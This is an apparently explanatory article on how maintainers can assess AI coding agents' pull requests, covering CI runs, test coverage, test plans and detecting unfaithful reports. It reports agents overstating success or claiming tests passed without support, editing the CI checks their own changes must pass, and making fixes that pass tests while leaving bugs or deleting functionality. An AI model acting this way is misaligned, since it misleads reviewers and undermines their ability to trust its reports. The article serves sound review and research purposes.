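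A human baseline should exclude bots and unlabelled agent work. In Barrak and colleagues' study, conventional bots such as dependency updaters opened about a third of the pull requests that were not openly labelled as agent work, and 12% of the rest contained agent traces. Agent and human changes should also be compared within repositories. Overall, projects merged changes whose only agent traces were in their commits 8.5 percentage points more often than human changes. Within the same repositories, after adjustment for size, tool and month, projects merged these changes 4 points less often than human ones. The overall figure was higher because developers tended to use agents this way in projects that merge most pull requests. No-check rates could mislead in the same way if agents were more popular in projects with little CI.

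There is no good later count either. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed GitHub Actions runs for 31,048 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. If the remaining pull requests had no completed run, about 8% of the subset would lack one. That figure includes rejected changes, and the data cover the same months of 2025, so they can't show whether the gap has changed since.

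### Failed checks and the chance of a merge

Ehsani and colleagues counted the failed check runs on the last commit of each of the 33,596 pull requests in the curated subset. Unmerged changes tended to have more failures than merged ones, with a Cliff's delta of 0.24. This means that if one picks a merged and an unmerged change at random, the probability that the unmerged one has more failures is 24 percentage points higher than the probability that the merged one does.

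In the study's statistical model, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. A change with the average 71% chance of being merged would have about a 68% chance with one more failure, and about 61% with three more. Developers merge many changes despite failed checks.

This result doesn't show how developers treat absent evidence. The model doesn't distinguish a change with no check run from one that passed every check, because both have zero failed checks. Its five variables also leave out the agent and the repository. Codex had by far the highest merge rate, and if it also worked in projects with fewer checks, that would explain part of the link between failed checks and merging.

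The team also read a sample of rejected changes, 562 of which were still accessible. They attributed 99 of these rejections to failed builds or tests. A larger group, 228, had been closed without any meaningful human response, so CI failures are only part of the reason agent changes go unmerged.

Success rates for individual agents can differ widely between studies. Shah and colleagues found that 94% of Codex's workflow runs succeeded, the highest rate of the five agents. Ghaleb found a rate of about 64%, the lowest, although both studies started from the same subset. Shah and colleagues kept only runs that the agent itself had triggered, which left 180 for Codex out of 61,837. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing an agent or relaxing a merge rule for one.

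### When the agent edits the CI configuration

A check run is also weaker evidence if the agent has changed the check. GitHub Actions normally runs the pull request's version of the workflow files, so if the date-parser agent removed the step that runs the tests, the job could still end in "success".

Ghaleb found that 2,383 pull requests in the curated subset, about 7%, edited CI configuration. Nearly all the edits were to GitHub Actions files. Projects merged 67.8% of these pull requests, compared with 71.8% of the others.

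The small overall gap depends heavily on which agents edit CI files most often, so it doesn't show that maintainers are generally more wary of CI edits. The pattern was strongly reversed for Copilot, with projects merging 58.7% of its pull requests with CI edits and 40.9% of the rest. Projects also merged Devin's pull requests more often when they included CI edits, by 11 percentage points, but merged Codex's less often, by 6.

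Workflow runs succeeded about equally often whether or not the agent had edited the configuration (75.6% and 74.9%). Ghaleb takes this as a sign that agents handle such edits reliably. But a run can also succeed because the edit made the check easier to pass, so a reviewer has to read the edited workflow to tell whether the edit was sound.

The problem is worse when one pull request changes both the program and its checks. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification, because the change helps define the test it must pass. In their data from June and July 2025, about 4.5% of agent changes modified both application code and deployment infrastructure, which includes CI files but also other items such as server definitions.

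### Counting the gap in one repository

A maintainer working in a single repository can find out what each check does and so avoid most of these problems. A workable protocol has five steps.

1. Define the population. Take every pull request merged in a recent period, such as the last 90 days, so that GitHub still has the check records. Search the account, branch name, description and all the original commits for agent traces. Keep explicit traces separate from cases where other evidence, such as a session log, suggests an agent. Call the rest "unmarked", as Manji does, and not "human". Count dependency bots separately.

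2. Fix the denominator. Count each merged pull request once, however many check runs it has. Otherwise, a change with 40 jobs will outweigh one with none.

3. Decide on exclusions before looking at the results. Documentation-only changes and merges from before the project had CI are reasonable ones. Report how many there were and how many lacked a check, so that readers can put them back.

4. Give each change one of the four states, using the head revision and the moment of the merge. Look at both check runs and commit statuses, but only those that build or test the code. If any check had failed, the change is "failed". If none had failed but one was inconclusive or still running, it is "inconclusive". If at least one had run and all that ran had passed, it is "passed". If none had run, it is "absent". Use "unknown" for deleted records.

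5. Report the results for each destination branch. Otherwise, merges within a stack, like the six in Manji's study, would look like failures to protect the main branch.

Suppose the date-parser library merged 50 agent changes in 90 days:

| Type of change | Merged | Absent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 10 | 5 |
| Code, into other branches | 8 | 3 |
| Code, into the main branch | 32 | 6 |
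| All | 50 | 14 |

Overall, 28% of agent changes were merged without a CI run, but the rate was 19% for code that went straight into the main branch. That second figure comes from 32 changes and has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 35%, so a shift of a few points next quarter would mean little. The maintainer should also count code changes to the main branch that were not marked as agent-written over the same 90 days. If, for example, 9 of 60 (15%) had no CI run, there would be no good reason to blame the agent for the missing runs, and it would make more sense to require CI for everyone than for agents alone.

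## Checking the tests that come with a change, and what passing them shows

A passing check run is only as informative as the tests it ran, and the date-parser library's existing tests may not cover the leap-year bug.

Suppose the maintainer therefore asks the agent for a test, and the agent pushes one. The maintainer can examine it in four steps:

1. Look for the test in the diff.
2. Find out whether it runs the changed lines.
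3. Run it on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass.
4. Imagine a wrong fix and work out whether the test would pass anyway.

The steps get harder. Anyone can spot a test file in a diff, but the maintainer can only think of a plausible wrong fix if they know what the parser is supposed to do.

### How often agents change tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from AIDev, so its data end in the summer of 2025. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed a test file. Edits to existing tests count toward this figure, so the share that added a new test may be lower.

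*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) covers all languages in AIDev's curated subset. It counts a pull request as having tests if it added or modified a file whose name or folder marks it as a test. The share of pull requests with tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from Codex, which opened about two thirds of the pull requests in the last three months and whose share with tests rose from 31% in May to 58% in July. Devin's share stayed at around a third throughout.

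| Agent | Pull requests with tests, July 2025 | Bug fixes with tests, whole period | Merged, without tests | Merged, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 58% | 36% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude Code | 55% | 45% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 44% | 46% | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Devin | 34% | 40% | 60.6% | 44.1% |
| Cursor | 23% | 27% | 75.6% | 71.6% |

The merge rates in the table also come from Haque and colleagues and exclude pull requests that were still open. More than half of each agent's bug fixes had no test, so the original date-parser fix was typical of its time.

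Neither study compares agents with people, but *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) does, using 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers searched each pull request and its commits for traces of five agents and found agent involvement in 18,375. The other 95,759 had no such trace, though some may contain unmarked agent work.

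Changes made with an agent included test code almost as often as those made without one, at 60.1% and 59.4% respectively. But agents did more of their work in repositories where people test less, which hid a difference. Milanese and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each repository its own baseline and compares changes of the same size. In a typical repository, 55.0% of the changes made with an agent included test code, against 45.8% of the others. In 114 of the 391 repositories, however, changes made with an agent included tests less often than the others.

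Changes made with an agent were also more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete old ones. This matters when a change alters what the program should do, because an old test can keep passing without checking the new behaviour. A reviewer of an agent's change should look at the existing tests for the same function as well as the new ones.

These results cover only merged changes, and half of the repositories had three stars or fewer. Still, they are more recent than the AIDev figures, and they do not support the idea that agents skip tests more often than the people they work with. A project that wants more tests probably needs to ask both people and agents for them.

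### Why projects merged more of the changes without tests

Projects in Dipongkor and colleagues' sample merged 1,346 of the 2,176 code changes that included test changes (62%) and 1,692 of the 2,211 that did not (77%). The lower rate for changes with tests doesn't show that tests hurt a change's chances or that reviewers don't care about them, because there are several other possible explanations.

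Size is one difference between pull requests with tests and those without. In Haque and colleagues' data, the median Codex pull request with tests had 133 added or deleted lines, compared with 39 for those without. For Claude Code, the medians were 1,736 and 183. Larger changes give a reviewer more to object to, and Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merge them less often, according to the summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

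The kind of change probably matters too. Of the Java code changes without tests, 38% were labeled as documentation, even though they also touched code. Many of these were presumably easy to accept.

Repositories also differ in how readily they merge agents' work. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes they received, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. If changes without tests are concentrated in repositories that merge nearly everything, those changes will have a high merge rate whatever reviewers think of tests.

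The gap also disappears in the wider sample. The merge rates in the table above are similar with and without tests for every agent except Devin, and weighting them by the number of pull requests gives roughly 76% for both groups. Part of the discrepancy comes from pull requests that change only tests, which projects merged 87% of the time. Haque and colleagues count these among pull requests with tests, while Dipongkor and colleagues leave them out of their 62% merge rate. Adding them raises that rate only to 66%, so the choice of languages and repositories must account for much of the rest.

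So the 15-point gap is poor evidence about what reviewers want. The counts are more useful for showing how often projects merge code without test changes. Of the 3,038 code changes merged in this sample, 56% included no test change.

### Whether any test runs the changed lines

A change without its own tests may still be well tested if the project's existing tests run the new code. A coverage tool can show this by recording which lines run during the tests. The usual measure for a pull request is diff coverage:

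diff coverage = added lines that the tests ran ÷ added lines that can run

Diff coverage excludes comments and blank lines. If 60 of the date parser's 84 changed lines can run and the tests run 45 of those 60, diff coverage is 75%. The maintainer should look at the 15 lines the tests did not run. If they include the lines that handle 29 February, the 75% is weak evidence that the change works.

Dipongkor and colleagues measured diff coverage for merged pull requests in 10 Java and 34 Python repositories. If a pull request changed tests, they ran the test suite with and without those changes to separate the effect of the agent's tests from that of the existing ones.

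| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| The same share in the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests with both code and test changes | 64 | 605 |
| Their coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their coverage with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
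| Share of them in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. A passing check run on one of these pull requests shows at most that the change did not break something else.

The last row of the table makes Java look worse than it is, because in 42% of the Java pull requests where the agent's tests added no coverage, the existing tests already ran every changed line. In Python the figure was only 8%, and three quarters of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests that didn't run any additional changed lines. Some of these tests may have crashed in the researchers' environment, for instance because they needed a database or a network connection, so the true share could be lower.

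Error handling had the least coverage. Tests missed 82% of the new Python statements that raise an error and 81% of the lines in blocks that catch one. The Java rates were similar but are based on far fewer lines. The date parser's error handling should reject 29 February 2027, but an agent that concentrates on making the 2028 date work could easily leave it untested.

Tests in pull requests written without an agent do not seem to be much better. Milanese and colleagues measured coverage for 3,619 pull requests that changed tests, from the 95 repositories where they could run the test suites. Among those that also changed program code, tests ran an estimated 51.3% of the new lines in pull requests written with an agent and 48.1% in those written without one, a difference well within the margin of error. They also found that the test and code changes in a pull request are often unrelated.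 In a typical repository, only 57.5% of the agent pull requests that changed both tests and program code had a changed test that called changed code. This is a minimum, because the analysis could not trace every call.

Even full coverage shows only that the lines ran. A test that calls a date parser with "29 Feb 2028" and ignores the result covers the same lines as one that compares the result with the correct date. In Milanese and colleagues' data, 6.4% of the test functions added in agents' pull requests contained no explicit check of the result, compared with 10.6% in other pull requests. Some of these call a helper function that does the checking, but the rest can fail only if the program crashes, and the reviewer has to read the test to tell which kind it is.

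### Failing before the fix and passing after it

A reviewer learns the most from a new test for a bug by running it on the code from both before and after the change. The test should fail on the earlier version, with only the new test file added, and pass on the head revision. If the environment is the same for both runs, the difference must come from the fix.

*ADAPT* (2026) describes a tool that uses this procedure to help an agent write tests for a pull request. If no test passes on the new version, the tool reports that the tests probably check for the wrong result or target the wrong behaviour. If no test fails on the old version, it reports that the tests are too general to detect the change. Once at least one test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, the tool lists the changed lines that such tests don't yet run, so that the agent can extend the tests.

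A reviewer can interpret the results in the same way but should also read the error message from the old version. If the new test calls a function that the fix introduced, it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, and that failure gives no information about the bug. For the date parser, the message should show that the old code rejected 29 February 2028.

The method suits bug fixes best. When an agent reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour, the tests should pass on both versions.

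A test can also meet the condition and still accept a bad fix. Two wrong fixes for the date parser are easy to imagine. One accepts 29 February in every year. The other accepts it in every year divisible by four, which is wrong for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Four possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Old parser | Correct fix | Accepts every 29 February | Accepts it every fourth year |
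|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb 2028 gives that date | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 29 Feb 2028 gives that date | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 29 Feb 2027 gives an error | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 29 Feb 2100 gives an error | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only the test for 29 February 2028 fails before the fix and passes after it, so only that test shows that the complaint was real and that the change addresses it. But it also passes with both wrong fixes. The tests for 2027 and 2100 catch the wrong fixes, but they pass on the old parser, which rejected every 29 February. A project that accepted only tests that fail before the fix would reject them. A good set of tests for a bug fix needs at least one test that fails on the old code, and usually some that pass on both versions but would fail if the fix changed more behavior than it should.

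The expected value matters as well. If the 2028 test checks only that the parser returns some date, a fix that returns 1 March will pass.

### When the fix is wrong and the tests still pass

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found a real fix whose tests failed before the change and passed after it, even though the reported problem remained. The bug was in Django, a framework for building websites. Django wraps a program's output in its own object. Calling "flush" on an output should send any waiting text immediately, but calling it on Django's wrapper did not flush the output underneath.

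The official test writes text through the wrapper, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the real output ever received a flush. An agent using a Qwen model made every write through the wrapper also trigger a flush but left the flush command broken. The test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's version, as it did with the official fix, because the two writes flushed the real output. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush alone, the agent's version failed. That version also crashed on outputs that can write but not flush, which had worked before.

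In another case, an agent fixed a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and its change passed the two tests selected for the task. The project's wider set of tests failed because the change had broken the normal way of retrieving a warning. Running all the tests was enough to expose this problem, while the Django case needed someone to notice that the test could pass for the wrong reason.

Gao studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, using two fairly small models, and examined selected cases closely. The study shows how passing tests can be misleading, but not how often they are.

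In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) asked agents to fix 112 old security bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They ran each fixed program ten times on the input that had triggered the bug, to see whether it still crashed. They also ran the project's existing tests. Finally, they ran tests the agent had not seen, which the project's developers had added with their own fix.

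| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests were almost useless for judging whether a fix worked. Sonnet 4.0's fixes passed them 97.3% of the time, but more than a fifth of the fixes did not even stop the crash. Existing tests are better suited to catching what a change breaks, as in the pytest case.

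The crash test was better, but about a third of the Opus 4.7 fixes that passed it failed the developers' tests. An example from the programming language PHP shows how this can happen. Its "range" function, which produces a list of values between two limits, crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. One possible fix rejects any pair that isn't two pieces of text. This stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects the number 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP is meant to accept. The developers' new test checks that pair, so the fix fails it.

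A fix that fails the developers' tests may still be correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to validate one particular change and not every acceptable solution. Le and colleagues recommend treating the pass rate on such tests as a lower bound on the quality of the fixes. The true share of good fixes from Opus 4.7 is therefore probably between 61% and 90%.

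*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks fixes with more than the developers' tests. It covers 213 security bugs in C and C++ programs, each with a correct fix and many generated inputs, some that trigger the bug and some harmless. A fix counts as a solution only if it stops all the crashes, gives the same results as the correct fix on the harmless inputs, and passes the project's tests. The three best agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the tasks but solved only 57% to 59%.

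These tasks were harder than average, because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. Of the 81 fixes by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller tests, 41 only added a check near the point of the crash, so the faulty value could still reach other parts of the program. In another task, an agent prevented a crash by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

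This suggests that reviewers should check the diff for deleted functionality, and for edits made where the error appeared that don't change the code that produced the bad value. A date-parser fix of the second kind might catch the error for 29 February and return 28 February. That would resolve the complaint about rejected dates, but the library would start returning wrong dates.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

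Security bugs are a special case, and a correct fix can still be unsuitable for a project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review ordinary bug fixes and other small changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An automatic grader runs tests on each solution.

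Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 agent contributions without knowing who or what had written them. All but 31 had passed the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate an agent could reasonably reach and scaled the agents' scores to it, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agent contributions that passed the tests.

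The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or had bugs of their own, and others broke code elsewhere. Better tests could have found these errors. But maintainers also rejected changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions, which tests of the program's behaviour don't measure. METR's result therefore doesn't show that half of all passing changes are faulty.

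The study probably made the agents look worse than they would in practice, because each had one attempt and couldn't revise its change in response to review comments, as a developer normally would. The newest model was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may well do better. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which some might otherwise have counted against a change. The maintainers also had no CI results, only METR's assurance that the contributions had passed a set of tests.

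The grader rarely rejected valid solutions. The 31 contributions that failed it covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found that it had rejected a valid solution for only one of those issues. In this small sample, a failed test was a much more reliable reason to reject a change than a passed test was to merge one.

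## Checking test plans and agents' reports of their own testing

When a change has no check run, and its tests are missing or too weak to show whether the change works, the reviewer has only what the author wrote about testing. The date-parser agent wrote only "all tests pass". Many projects expect more detail, usually under the heading "Test plan".

### Where test plans come from

Phabricator, a code review tool that began at Facebook, required authors to write a test plan before they could send a change for review, unless the project had switched the requirement off.

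Phabricator's *Differential User Guide* defines a test plan as a repeatable list of steps that records what the author did to verify the change. A good plan convinces the reviewer that the author was thorough, and it has enough detail for someone who doesn't know the change to check how it behaves. The guide's advice, adapted from Facebook's internal documentation, is to cover error cases as well as normal use, and to include measurements when the change is meant to make a program faster.

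A test plan can still be very short. epriestley's *Allow "Test Plan" to be disabled in config* (April 2012) made Phabricator's test plan field optional, because projects had often requested this and had different ideas about testing. In the test plan for that change, the developer checked that the field appeared, switched it off in the settings, and checked that it had disappeared. Anyone with a copy of the program could have repeated these steps in a minute or two.

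Despite the name, then, a test plan in Phabricator's sense is a record of checks that someone has already done.

### A plan is not a record

Coding agents often use the heading differently. *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code* (calvinfo, 2025) is an unofficial copy of the instructions that Claude Code works from. It is a year old, so current versions may differ. Its template for a pull request description had a "Test plan" section, where the agent was to put a checklist of TODOs for testing the change. The steps for opening a pull request included reading the commits and the diff, but not running tests or copying in earlier results. Anthropic's *Commit Commands*, the page for a Claude Code add-on that opens pull requests, also mentions "test plan checklists".

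A reviewer who is used to Phabricator's meaning could easily mistake such a list for a record, when it may only contain things nobody has done yet. The wording usually helps to distinguish the two. "Parse 29 Feb 2028 and expect a date" is a plan, while "parsed 29 Feb 2028 and got that date" is a record, or at least a claim to be one.

Some projects separate planned tests from completed ones. AutoGPT's *Pull Request Template* has one box for having made a test plan and another for having tested the change according to it, which removes the ambiguity about whether a listed test was run.

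It also matters who did the checking. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recommends that review tools distinguish AI-generated claims from evidence a person has validated. A description can make this distinction in a few words, such as "the agent ran these tests; I repeated the last one".

### A five-step scale

Descriptions can be sorted by how much they record about the checks behind a change. Suppose that the date-parser library is written in Python and that the agent has added three tests, for 29 February in 2028, 2027 and 2100, to the existing 41. Its description could then take any of these forms:

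| Step | What the description contains | The date-parser description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No plan | "Accept 29 February in leap years." |
| 2 | A plan with nothing marked done | The same sentence and three empty boxes: "Parse 29 Feb 2028, expect that date", "Parse 29 Feb 2027 and 29 Feb 2100, expect errors", "Run the parser's tests" |
| 3 | A claim of success | "Accept 29 February in leap years. All tests pass." |
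| 4 | Commands with output | "Ran `pytest tests/test_parser.py`: 44 passed." |
| 5 | Commands with output, revision and environment | "At commit 3f9c2ab with no uncommitted edits, Python 3.13 on Linux, UTC, English locale: `pytest tests/test_parser.py` gave 44 passed. The same tests on the old parser gave 43 passed and 1 failed (29 Feb 2028 rejected). Other time zones not tested." |

The original description was at step 3. Ticking the three boxes in the plan would leave it there, since a tick is just another claim.

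The scale measures what a description records, not how useful it is to a reviewer. A plan with unchecked boxes can be more useful than a bare claim, because the maintainer could work through the three boxes in a few minutes.

Step 5 adds the revision that step 4 lacks and gives another person what they need to repeat the check. An agent could still invent the output, but an invention this detailed is easy to expose. Step 5 does not establish whether the 44 tests are any good.

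Like an approval, even a description at step 5 goes out of date when someone pushes another commit.

### How often descriptions have a usable test plan

No one seems to have published a count of how many agent-authored changes come with a test plan or a command someone could rerun. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compares the descriptions of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, but it scores them by length and density of stylistic features, and averages of those scores don't show how many descriptions record a check.

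More is known about what projects request. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found instruction files for agents in 26.3%. Among the files with rules about pull request descriptions, 27.2% required a test plan or other verification evidence. This was the most common requirement, just ahead of filling in the project's template. Of the repositories with instruction files, 49.7% had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done, or roughly 13% of all repositories examined.

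These figures are approximate, since language models did the labelling and a human reviewer often disagreed with them about a statement's topic. They also measure only what projects ask for. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents broke 43.1% of the applicable project rules in its test, so a written request for a test plan doesn't guarantee one.

A project can use the five-step scale to do its own count. It can include and exclude the same changes as in a count of missing CI runs. For each merged change, the person counting reads the description as it stood at the merge and any comments in which the author reported test results, then records the highest step reached by any check of the changed behaviour. Code formatting checks don't count.

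A keyword search can count empty test plans, because a project's template may put the words "test plan" into every description. It is better for two people to score the same sample separately and report how often they agreed. For descriptions at step 5, they should also try running some of the commands, since a command that looks complete may depend on a file that only the agent had.

Suppose the maintainer scores the 32 code changes that the library merged into its main branch in 90 days:

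| Step | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1. No plan | 7 |
| 2. A plan with nothing marked done | 6 |
| 3. A claim of success | 13 |
| 4. Commands with output | 5 |
| 5. Commands with output, revision and environment | 1 |

The maintainer could truthfully report that 78% of the descriptions mentioned testing, that 19% showed a command with its output, or that 3% had a check another person could repeat, so anyone who publishes such a rate should give the whole distribution. It also helps to report this distribution separately for changes with no check run. A bare claim of success does little harm when the head revision also has a passing run, but without a run, the claim may be all the reviewer has.

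### What agents get wrong when they report their work

Nobody has measured how often a claim such as "all tests pass" is false in agents' pull requests. The closest evidence comes from conversations between agents and the developers using them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in public repositories, logged with the developers' consent. It calls a report unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about what the agent did or achieved, whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

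In one session, a developer asked an agent to repair a program that kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but it had no basis for saying that the edit solved the problem.

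To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a developer disputed a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They classified 339 claims and left another 56 unresolved because the records didn't show the state of the work clearly enough.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and said the user would now see everything, but the page still requested 100 |
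| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent edited a list on the settings page and credited the edit to a different part of the program |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

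Only 21 of the 339 claims (6.2%) misreported what a check or lookup had found. Much more often, the agent had done real work but overstated it. In 110 cases it called something complete when a part was missing, in 71 it promised behaviour under conditions the code didn't handle, and in another 56 it treated a real edit or a narrow check as proof that a whole feature worked. A reviewer who only asks whether the tests passed would miss most of these errors.

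The proportions cover only errors that a developer noticed and an agent admitted, so errors that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented. Correcting an error took a median of three more messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

### How common unfaithful reports are

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the session up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim and 100 had two or more.

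For this figure, the researchers labelled a claim unfaithful only if they had evidence against it or identified an assertion that went beyond what the records established. The absence of a test was not enough on its own. If the date-parser agent had written "I changed the parser to accept 29 February in leap years", and the diff showed that change, the lack of a test run wouldn't have made the report unfaithful. But "All tests pass" asserts a result, so it would have been an unsupported claim if a complete session log contained no test run.

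The researchers applied the rule to one borderline case, in which an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed before, the command succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. Nobody had checked that the file was there, but the researchers accepted the claim because the record supported it well enough.

When the researchers couldn't settle a claim from the records, they left it unresolved and didn't count it as unfaithful, so the 37% may leave out some false claims. The figure also includes any unfaithful claim, even a wrong count of tasks, so it is not the share of reports that were wrong about testing.

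The rate also comes from reports made to developers during working sessions, not from pull requests. The developers could object at once and often did. A pull request description usually comes at the end of the work, perhaps after several corrections, which might make it more accurate. But it may also summarise hours of work for a reader who saw none of it, which leaves more room for overstatement. The developers in SWE-chat were early users of a logging tool, and their projects were all public, so company projects could have a different rate.

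*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agent-written pull requests had descriptions highly inconsistent with the code. Some described changes that the agent hadn't made, and others greatly understated the scope of the change. These pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge. The 1.7% is compatible with the 37% because it counts only severe mismatches between a description and a diff, while the 37% counts any unsupported claim in a report, including claims about test runs, which a diff can't confirm or refute. A reviewer can catch some severe mismatches quickly by looking for an empty diff, a very short description of a large change, or leftover placeholder text such as "[WIP]".

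### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the session record. They gave it their list of typical errors and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

The program's macro-F1 score was 93.06%. F1 combines precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, which is the share of the errors that the program catches:

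F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. When the program flagged a claim as unfaithful, it was wrong about one time in eleven (90.9% precision), and it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight (87.0% recall). When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it scored 80.42% and missed four in ten of them. The list of typical errors probably helped, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

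A reviewer on GitHub could rarely use such a tool, because it needs the full record of the agent's session. A developer who runs the agent, or a company that keeps the logs, could check the report before opening the pull request. A person would still have to look at false alarms, such as the installation case, where the program required an extra confirmation that the researchers considered unnecessary.

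### Ten claims of a fix

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of code fixes against the code itself. The announcements came from a coordinating account on AITRAP, a platform where 19 agents solve problems together. In each one, the account claimed that a particular file now contained a specific protection, such as a check on the input. Lei and Lei found the protection in the named file for six of the ten announcements, and the other four failed the check.

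The authors' own breakdown of this result doesn't establish that any of the ten fixes was missing. In two of the four failures, the protection was in a different file. In a third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder the authors hadn't searched. The fourth verdict can't be reproduced, because the authors didn't document the rule behind it and the protection does appear in the code. The breakdown also doesn't show that the other six fixes worked, since the authors read the code without running it.

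The sample is tiny, and the authors operate both the platform and the account that made the announcements. Still, of the eight announcements that gave enough detail for someone to look up the fix, four pointed to a place where the authors' check failed. A precise claim can be wrong, but the detail lets a reviewer discover the error.

### How well agents check their own work

Agents usually check their work in some way, so a report that "all tests pass" is often based on a check they ran. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and ran the official grader on it so they could compare the result with the agent's own check.

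| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Agents checked their first complete solution | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the agent's check found an error | 61.43% |
| Solutions that were wrong when the agent's check found an error | 92.65% |
| Solutions that were correct when the agent's check found no error | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.36% |

An agent's report of a problem deserves much more trust than its report of success. Agents were nearly always right when they found an error, but only about half of the solutions in which they found none were correct.

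That last figure would be higher on easier tasks, where more of the first solutions would be correct. The results imply that only around three in ten were correct here. Correct solutions passed the agent's check about 90% of the time and wrong ones somewhat under 40%. A pass roughly doubles the odds that a solution is right, which makes it useful but far from decisive evidence. The agents also improved many of their solutions afterwards, and final success rates were on average 25 points higher than for the first solutions.

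The timing of agents' tests is another weakness. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied seven coding models and found that a recognised checking command followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of the steps in which an agent edited files, before the next edit or the end of the run. Some checks may have gone unrecognised. These low rates are compatible with Luo and colleagues' 99.53%, because an agent can make many edits and then check the result once. An agent's test output therefore often covers several edits at once, and output from the middle of a session may describe code that no longer exists.

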